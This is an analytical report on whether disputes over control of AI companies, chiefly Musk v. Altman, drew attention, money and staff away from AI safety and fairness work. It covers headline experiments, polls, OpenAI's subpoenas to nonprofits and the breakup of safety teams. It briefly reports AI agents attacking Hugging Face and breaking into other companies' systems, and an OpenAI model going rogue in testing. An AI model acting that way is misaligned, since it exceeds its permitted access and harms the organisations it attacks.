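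The researchers assigned some participants to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, they rated only whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. The researchers then realised that "capability" might mix likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment participants instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

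The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the control group. The table gives the measured changes. The p-values, which the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses, show how easily chance could produce a difference that large. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

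| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
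| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, and the other is a fall of 0.42 points in the expected impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, where a rough calculation from the unadjusted p-value puts the true change between −0.2 and +0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely. In every group in the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

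Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once accepted the distraction argument, publicly said in response to the paper that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The qualifier "automatically" matters because the experiments left out several ways one subject could displace another.

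If reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias, reading about Musk and Altman probably does not either. The comparison is imperfect because headlines about extinction present AI as dangerous, which may make its other dangers more believable. Headlines about a billionaire's text messages might not have that effect, and could even make AI seem like celebrity gossip.

More importantly, the experiments didn't make anyone choose between risks. Participants could read a story about extinction without missing one about bias, and could give every risk a high rating. But a reporter who spends the day in court can't spend it investigating a chatbot. The experiments also measured people's opinions just after they read a few headlines, not what editors publish, legislators discuss or foundations fund.

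### Searches and government agendas in 2023

The 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cited against the distraction claim partly addresses this question. It used Google searches from before and after spring 2023, when warnings about extinction suddenly became prominent, and a statistical model intended to separate the effect of those warnings from growing interest in AI generally.

Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in extinction was higher, people searched more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and less for copyright. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally varied), but the model estimated that they would have risen slightly more without the talk of extinction, so a subject can gain attention overall and still lose some to another. The model left out other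 possible influences on searches, and its author considered the evidence weak.

The same analysis looked at governments. Between June and November 2023, while extinction was much in the news, members of Congress introduced seven bipartisan bills on subjects such as deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. But at the international AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Because a summit has a fixed number of sessions, adding one subject can mean leaving out another.

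No comparable count exists for the disputes, although Congress publishes its hearings, bills and speeches. Evidence from 2026 suggests that legislators could attend to both subjects. Documents from Musk's lawsuit led a House committee to investigate Altman's business dealings. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress were also demanding urgent action over the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigation must have taken some of the committee's time, but it is unknown whether its staff would otherwise have looked at safety.

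### What polls found during and after the trial

No pollster appears to have published how many Americans followed Musk v. Altman, or whether those who did became more or less worried about AI. Polls show that the public was worried at the time. In May 2026, as the trial was ending, Axios reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which more than 70 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. It also cited a Gallup survey in which only 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. An Associated Press report on the verdict, carried by Broadband Breakfast, mentioned Americans' low opinion of AI and their worries about job losses, so at least some trial coverage mentioned a harm that was not at issue in the case.

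In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of respondents held that view. A different organisation ran the earlier poll, and differences in method and wording can easily move a result by several points, so the lower figure doesn't mean that concern had fallen. A fall would also be surprising after a summer of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that more than 90 percent of Americans thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI.

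With concern this high, it is hard to argue that the trial made the public forget about AI's dangers. But a poll can't show whether concern would have been higher without the trial. People can also tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having heard of a single safety test, so their level of concern doesn't measure how much they know about AI safety.

### Meta's team in November 2023

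On Saturday 18 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, The Information reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as bias in the company's systems, and moved most of the team's members to generative AI products. Reuters, CNBC and other outlets repeated the news that weekend, while reporters who covered AI were trying to find out who was running OpenAI.

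The news about Meta seems like the kind of story that Eisensee and Strömberg would expect to lose coverage to bigger news. It was important enough for several outlets to report, but not to draw attention away from the most famous dismissal in the industry. On a quieter weekend, more reporters might have called members of the team or asked legislators to comment. However, nobody has published a count of the coverage, and it is unclear how much the story would ordinarily have received.

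Similar events are poor comparisons for Meta's case. Microsoft's dismissal of its ethics and society team became public in March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, so that story also competed with major news for attention. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 attracted much more notice, but Jan Leike had resigned and publicly accused the company of neglecting safety, and no one at Meta gave reporters a comparable story.

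Even if the crisis reduced coverage of the Meta story, it increased attention to other risks. Journalists asked whether the board had dismissed Altman over safety, and Reuters reported that week that some researchers had warned the directors about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The crisis may therefore have increased coverage of catastrophic risk while reducing coverage of fairness. Combining the two subjects in one category could hide this difference.

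Meta could not have planned to hide its news behind the crisis, because Altman's dismissal surprised almost everyone. Trial dates, however, are public months ahead. A company that wanted to close a safety team quietly in 2026 could have chosen the day Altman testified, although there is no evidence that any company did.

### Coxon's resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

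In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the thread's views at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received. Views are a crude measure of attention, since one person can account for several and many people scroll past without reading. But established news organisations also took up the story quickly. MPR News carried the Associated Press's report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the next day. Within a week, *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) described talk of existential risk as having gone mainstream.

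Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *AISN #81* that the heads of leading AI companies added to the surge of attention by calling for a slowdown. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, campaigns on extinction risk and so had reason to welcome the surge, but Kahn's article in a business magazine supports the newsletter's account.

Several disputes, including Apple's suit against OpenAI, were under way at the time, but a safety story still dominated AI news. However, no major trial was in session that week, so the episode can't show what would have happened if Coxon had resigned while Musk was testifying.

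Coxon's case shows that a safety story can have the drama that Hilgartner and Bosk thought a problem needs to attract public attention. He gave reporters a named person who had given up a valuable job, a simple accusation, and a senior colleague who agreed with him. Bias in a hiring system seldom produces a story like that. The attention he attracted was overwhelmingly about extinction, so if fairness gets too little coverage, corporate control disputes are only one of the topics displacing it.

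Campaigners can also use a company's big financial events to attract attention. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that it gained more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and the statement's organisers evidently expected news coverage of it to bring them readers.

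### How to measure displacement

Fetzer and Garg (2025) used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to track how coverage changed after natural disasters. Their method, an event study, compares coverage before and after an event whose date is known. Researchers could use it to test whether Musk v. Altman drew coverage away from AI safety and fairness. They would collect every AI story from a large group of outlets between, say, January and August 2026, and record whether each story dealt with the dispute, safety, fairness or some combination, and how prominently the outlet displayed it.

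Researchers could estimate the effect of covering the trial by comparing outlets that sent a reporter to Oakland with similar outlets that relied on news agencies. A before-and-after comparison alone could not separate that effect from the effects of other events that spring. If the first group went from 20 safety and fairness stories a week to 15 during the trial, while the second went from 20 to 18, other news would account for a fall of two, and covering the trial would account for an estimated fall of three. If the first group then published 23 a week for a while after the verdict, the trial would have mostly delayed those stories.

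Outlets that sent reporters were probably already more interested in AI, so researchers would have to check that coverage at these outlets and at the others had followed similar trends before the trial. The jury's quick verdict would help, because it unexpectedly freed reporters whom editors had set aside for longer deliberations. Researchers could also follow Eisensee and Strömberg and look at reports whose release dates were unrelated to the trial, such as regulators' audits. If reports released on days when the court sat received less coverage than similar reports released on other days, the trial probably displaced some coverage.

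Finding out how the trial affected readers would require a more realistic experiment than Hoes and Gilardi's. Participants could see a page of ten headlines and have time to open only three. A randomly chosen half would see some headlines about the trial, and the rest would see ordinary business headlines in their place. The researchers would record how many safety and fairness stories people opened, and a week later ask them to rank the issues they wanted Congress to deal with. Because people have to put one issue above another in a ranking, it could reveal a trade-off that separate ratings would not.

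## Evidence on time and money spent on litigation

Lawsuits use up money and working hours, which companies can count more easily than public attention. In counterclaims filed against Musk and xAI on 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk had designed every phase of his campaign to make the company "divert resources", spend money or both. OpenAI described the campaign as consisting of his public attacks, a demand for company records, his lawsuits and his $97.375 billion bid.

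### What OpenAI said the campaign cost

OpenAI gave the most detail about the bid. Its board met to discuss the offer and what to do if Musk escalated, commissioned legal and financial analyses, and had senior employees brief it. The directors unanimously rejected the offer after four days. OpenAI said it had paid advisers and lost employees' time, but it gave no figure for either.

OpenAI had a legal reason to describe these losses. It brought one counterclaim under California's unfair competition law, so, like the four nonprofits that sued in November 2026, it had to show that it had lost money or property. Its other counterclaim accused Musk of interfering with its business relationships and sought damages, including punitive damages. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by counting every hour it spent on the bid as a loss. The losses could still be real, since a board can hardly ignore an offer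 of nearly $100 billion.

OpenAI did not say that the bid took anyone away from safety work, even though in the same document it attacked xAI's safety record and warned that a takeover by Musk would threaten OpenAI's mission. The omission is weak evidence that the bid took no one away, because few companies would volunteer in court that their own safety work had slipped.

Musk's bid took some time from at least one person responsible for safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, was one of the ten directors who had to consider it. He works for OpenAI part-time, so an afternoon spent on the bid would take up a larger share of his hours there than of a full-time employee's. But a few hours over four days matter little unless a safety decision was waiting for him, and there is no sign that one was.

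OpenAI also warned that the bid could make fundraising harder, which would have left less money for all its work, including safety. This does not seem to have happened. On 31 March 2025, nine days before filing the counterclaims, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion.

Musk asked the court to dismiss or postpone the counterclaims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in August 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), and both counterclaims survived (Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025). The law protects most statements people make as part of a lawsuit, but the judge decided that Musk's promotion of his bid in the media was too far removed from the courtroom to qualify (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025).

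At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so she did not find that Musk had cost OpenAI anything. The jury's verdict did not address this either, and no court appears to have ruled on whether Musk's bid was a sham or what it cost.

### Research on lawsuits and innovation

Economists have studied how lawsuits affect research at large companies, but not how they affect safety research. In *Patent Trolls* (2019), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Duke Kominers examined lawsuits by firms that own patents but make no products. They compared public companies that settled with such a firm, or lost to it in court, with companies that got their cases dismissed. In a 2014 version of the paper, the companies that settled or lost later spent an average of $211 million less on research and development than the others.

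Patent trolls tend to sue companies with plenty of cash, so comparing the companies they sued with those they didn't would be misleading. Cohen, Gurun and Kominers avoided this problem by studying only companies that trolls had sued, and comparing those whose cases were dismissed with those whose cases were not. However, judges are more likely to dismiss weak cases, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

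The $211 million figure does not apply to OpenAI, which defeated Musk in court. OpenAI has more in common with the companies that got their cases dismissed. The study uses those companies as its baseline, so it can't show how much research a company gives up while winning. The study also measures all research and development together, and a company that cuts the total could protect its safety team or cut it first.

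Catherine Tucker's 2014 study of medical imaging software comes closer to measuring what happens during a lawsuit. She found that when a patent troll sued several makers of the software, their sales of it fell by about a third relative to sales of similar products that the patents did not cover. She attributed the drop to the companies not improving the disputed products while the case continued. If lawsuits mainly delay work on the matter in dispute, Musk's suit should have delayed OpenAI's restructuring more than its safety testing.

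*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2021), by Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso, examines lawsuits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf. These suits are more like Musk's because shareholders usually accuse directors of betraying their duties, much as Musk accused Altman of betraying a charity. Twenty-three American states made such suits harder to bring by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act first. The states changed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare companies in a state that had just done so with companies in states that had not. Where suits became harder to bring, companies spent more on research and obtained more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Lin, Liu and Manso argue that managers who fear being sued avoid experiments that might fail.

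Their study concerns the threat of a lawsuit rather than the time spent on one, and that threat could increase safety work. An AI executive who fears a lawsuit might postpone a risky release or order more tests, so the company would produce fewer new products and do more safety work. The research gives good reason to think that litigation affects what companies invent, but it doesn't show that it reduces safety research.

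### Legal bills and executives' time

Neither Musk nor OpenAI appears to have published its total legal costs for Musk v. Altman, but there is a figure for a smaller case, xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for a second time on 15 June 2026 and did not let xAI amend it again (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI asked her to make xAI pay more than $1 million towards OpenAI's legal expenses (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, but a judge in a trade secrets case can order a plaintiff who sued in bad faith to pay the other side's.

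OpenAI is seeking about $1 million from xAI, or roughly 0.003 percent of its projected 2026 revenue of about $35 billion.

Musk v. Altman must have cost far more, since it went to a three-week trial with hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As a deliberately high estimate, if OpenAI paid 50 lawyers for two years, and each billed 2,000 hours a year at $2,000 an hour, the total would be $400 million. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026. The real bill was probably much smaller, and even $400 million is only about 0.3 percent of the $122 billion that investors put into OpenAI in March 2026.

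A company that spends $200 million a year on lawyers doesn't normally take the whole amount out of its safety budget, though that sum would pay for a great deal of safety work. If the company spread the cost evenly over its other spending, and 2 percent of that spending went to safety, the safety budget would lose $4 million. If it raised more money from investors instead, the safety budget might lose nothing.

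Executives' time is harder to replace. Altman, Brockman and Bret Taylor all had to testify, and witnesses in a case this large spend days preparing with lawyers. If the case took 20 of Altman's working days in 2026, it used about 8 percent of his working year. The loss to safety depends on how he would otherwise have spent those days. If he normally gives 5 percent of his time to safety, safety work lost one day of his time. The "code red" memo of December 2025 suggests he would have given much of the rest to ChatGPT.

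If a safety decision needed Altman's approval in the week he testified, it could have been seriously delayed, and an average like this might not show it. Nobody has reported such a delay, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

Testifying at the trial took little time from OpenAI's current safety staff. Mira Murati, Rosie Campbell and Natasha McCauley, who gave much of the evidence about safety, had all left the company, though Kolter had not. OpenAI's lawyers may have asked employees who test models to search for documents or explain them, but the company has not said how many hours, if any, this took.

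### The subpoenas to nonprofits

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), a report in The Verge, describes how a man brought legal documents from OpenAI to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma on 19 August 2025. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The documents were two 15-page subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony), one for Johnston and one for the Midas Project. Johnston told The Verge that the organisation had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. OpenAI takes in $1 million every 15 minutes, which would fund the Midas Project at that level for more than 13 years.

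OpenAI sent the subpoenas to gather evidence for its defence against Musk. By October, at least seven nonprofits had reported receiving one, and NBC News reached the same count, according to Futurism. All of them had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Two, the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, gave The Verge no details of what OpenAI wanted. The table shows what is known about the other five.

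| Recipient | What OpenAI asked for | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Nine categories of documents, covering its funders, OpenAI's structure and a California AI safety bill, among other subjects | Free legal help, which saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars |
| The Midas Project | All its funding sources, and documents about OpenAI's governance and investors | Every insurer it approached refused to sell it legal insurance |
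| San Francisco Foundation | Its links to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta, and everything it had on OpenAI's structure | None reported |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents about two other California bills, one on AI safety and one that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring | None reported |
| Future of Life Institute | Requests that its director, Anthony Aguirre, called "quite broad" | None reported |

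The request that caused the most anger concerned SB 53, a California bill that Encode had worked on. The bill requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risks. *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the full list of demands from a copy posted by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The seventh demand was for all Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Mowshowitz is fiercely critical of the subpoenas, but the wording comes from OpenAI's document.

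A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, while the legislature was still considering the bill. In October, Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, according to Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Johnston suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to bury his group, the Midas Project, in paperwork during the weeks when the attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide on OpenAI's restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

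### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

Kwon replied that Encode had sided with Musk in court by filing its amicus brief and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. He gave a similar reason for subpoenaing other groups whose campaigns against the restructuring matched Musk's position. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to find out who funded the groups and whether those funders owned shares in rival companies.

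These suspicions had some basis. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause. OpenAI had already described that pause in its counterclaims as a way to hold the company back while Musk and others caught up. OpenAI also says on a web page about Musk that there is evidence he coordinated with Zuckerberg against the company (OpenAI), which would explain the questions about Meta. The feud had evidently made OpenAI more inclined to see safety campaigns as the work of its competitors.

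Much of what OpenAI demanded, however, had little to do with Musk. Calvin and Johnston said that Musk did not fund them, and Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI so. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

Kwon answered that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents on a subject and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. This is true of most large lawsuits, but a nonprofit needs a lawyer to do the negotiating. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that complying with the subpoenas and asking a court to cancel them would both be expensive, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. After seeing how much OpenAI was demanding about Musk's plans for the company, a judge in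 the Musk case said the court was reconsidering its decision to allow that line of discovery.

OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, was among the critics. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking up. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public, and could engage more productively with a bill like SB 53. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after the failed attempt to remove Altman, praised some of the company's research but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work".

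Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to make it consistent with other rules. OpenAI made those suggestions on 11 August 2025, the month it served most of the subpoenas, in a letter to California's governor titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The company wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

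### How much work the subpoenas displaced

Musk's lawsuit made the subpoenas to Calvin and Johnston possible, because OpenAI had no power to demand documents from outside groups until somebody sued. If Calvin is right that the lawsuit was a pretext, OpenAI might have pressured its critics in some other way without it. The Decoder reported that several of the groups had also faced complaints from the company. But a group can answer a complaint without searching through years of private messages.

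None of the seven organisations has published a count of the hours it lost. Encode had three full-time employees. If the subpoena took up two of Calvin's weeks in the six weeks before the governor signed SB 53 at the end of September, Encode would have lost two of its 18 staff-weeks, or 11 percent, when its work on the bill mattered most. Over a year of 150 staff-weeks, the same loss would be just over 1 percent. At the Midas Project, two weeks of Johnston's time would be all of the organisation's staff time for those weeks.

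Encode chose to enter the case, and an organisation that does so should expect some questions, but the Midas Project had filed nothing in it.

SB 53 became law despite the subpoenas. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded to the refusal. He waited until the governor had signed the bill to tell the full story, because he didn't want the news to focus on Encode's fight with OpenAI rather than the bill's effects. Encode might have won a stronger law with more time, but there is no evidence that it lost any provision for lack of time.

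In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law by releasing a new coding model, and OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). By August OpenAI was asking the state to add rules to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

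The groups also kept working. Staff from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote the September 2026 assessment of whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to California. Calvin's account of the subpoena spread widely online and may have brought Encode new supporters, which would offset some of the lost time.

The subpoenas also drew attention away from the San Francisco Foundation's campaign for the attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets, which the foundation regards as belonging to the public. That campaign was about who should benefit from AI's profits, so it comes closer to fairness work than anything Encode was doing. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique" that produced news stories about subpoenas instead of about the restructuring.

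This is the most direct case of diversion on record. The link to the lawsuit is clear, and several of the groups that had to respond were doing safety work at the time. Evidence of the burden comes mostly from the groups themselves, which had reason to stress it, but OpenAI's own documents confirm how much it asked of them. The groups probably lost little work. If each of the seven lost a full month of one employee's time, the total would be seven months of one person's work.

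Some of the harm could continue after the subpoenas have been answered. At least one insurer told Johnston it was turning him down because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A one-person organisation without legal insurance has good reason to drop an investigation that might provoke another large company. The Midas Project also relies on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and OpenAI demanded records of those conversations. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted, but a former employee who read about the subpoenas might decide not to talk to him.

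## What happened to safety and fairness teams

An AI company that closes a safety team can lose far more work than the few months of staff time the nonprofits probably spent on the subpoenas. OpenAI, Twitter and xAI all broke up or lost such teams during or soon after fights over control. Google, Microsoft and Meta went through similar upheavals in their fairness teams between 2020 and 2023, though nobody was contesting control of those companies.

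### Superalignment and the 20 percent promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never learned whether this meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

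Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to the promised 20 percent. When it asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets, senior managers routinely refused. In April 2026 the New Yorker, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that was on OpenAI's oldest machines. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, who reportedly told him the promise had never been realistic.

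How badly OpenAI missed its target depends on what it promised. Suppose it had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and owed the team 5 units a year. If its total had grown to 200 by early 2024 and the team got 2 percent, the team received 4 units, slightly less than it was owed. If the total had stayed at 100 and the team got 1 percent, the team received a fifth of what it was owed. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it may still have been on schedule when it closed the team after ten months. It could have kept the promise through other teams, but it appears never to have published figures showing that it did.

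Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work after Altman did. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of it from the start.

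This is the best evidence that a control dispute damaged safety work inside an AI company. The sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to the team, but someone who had just tried to remove the chief executive would probably have lost influence. Still, the dispute can explain only a small part of the gap between what the team was promised and what it received. If the team's share fell from 2 percent to 1 percent after the dispute, the dispute accounts for one percentage point of the gap, and the other 18 points were already missing.

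Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Altman and Brockman responded that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean a shift towards testing models under development and away from theories about how to control future ones.

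OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. A defender of the decision argued in Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, that DeepMind and Meta had also recently merged their safety teams with other groups. He doubted the evidence that OpenAI was trivialising safety because it came largely from people who had just lost a power struggle. That is a reason to be careful with Leike's account, but Leike gave up a senior job to make his complaint, and the reports about computing power came from several other people.

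More safety staff left that summer. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned earlier that year, said that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024)). Some of those who left continued the work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning to lead a team working on much the same problem.

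### OpenAI's later reorganisations

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which Rosie Campbell described at the trial. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported him saying that OpenAI was not ready for the technology it was trying to build. He thought no other leading company was ready either, and he wanted more freedom to publish. Musk's second lawsuit had been under way for more than two months, but Brundage did not give it as a reason for leaving.

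A month before, OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed the changes and described them as routine for a fast-moving company (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became "chief futurist" and left in July. He had publicly criticised OpenAI's subpoenas four months before the team's closure became public, but there is no evidence that the two were connected.

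A larger change came in July 2026, less than two months after the verdict in Musk v. Altman. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems group since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became its interim head. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety staff under a head of research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

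In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that the newspaper had described much the same arrangement. OpenAI had given the work to senior people in existing teams, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

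The company and the newspaper therefore disagreed mainly over whether specialists who report to the same executive are still a team. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its share sale. If that report is right, this is the closest link between any of these reorganisations and a plan to raise money. But a share sale doesn't necessarily involve a dispute, and streamlining could leave the number of tests unchanged.

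### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 the Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the work of explaining its safety measures to the public. He was the main author of the current version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. His team also wrote system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes with its models. In *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开*, the Chinese technology reporter 程 (2026) compared system cards to nutrition labels and noted that OpenAI had not named a successor.

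Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches at OpenAI, an average of one every three and a half months during his time there. He wrote that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI usually releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson thought this was becoming too dangerous as the models improved, and wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

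His evidence included OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He did not accuse his colleagues of bad faith, and called them smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026)). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)).

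An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The August pause in work on Astra fits that description, but it followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it also fits Robinson's criticism that OpenAI adds safeguards after something goes wrong.

Robinson complained about the pace of launches, which competition explains better than litigation does. Less than four weeks earlier, Jacob Coxon had made a similar complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI when he left Anthropic, where the founders were not fighting each other for control.

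OpenAI had also just dismissed three employees, whom the Wall Street Journal identified as alignment and safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Achiam replied that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were related to safety.

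### Twitter and xAI

Twitter had a team called Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META), unrelated to the company Meta. Rumman Chowdhury led the team, whose fairness work sometimes reflected badly on Twitter. In 2021 it found that the software Twitter used to crop photographs favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Later that year Twitter published research showing that its algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied.

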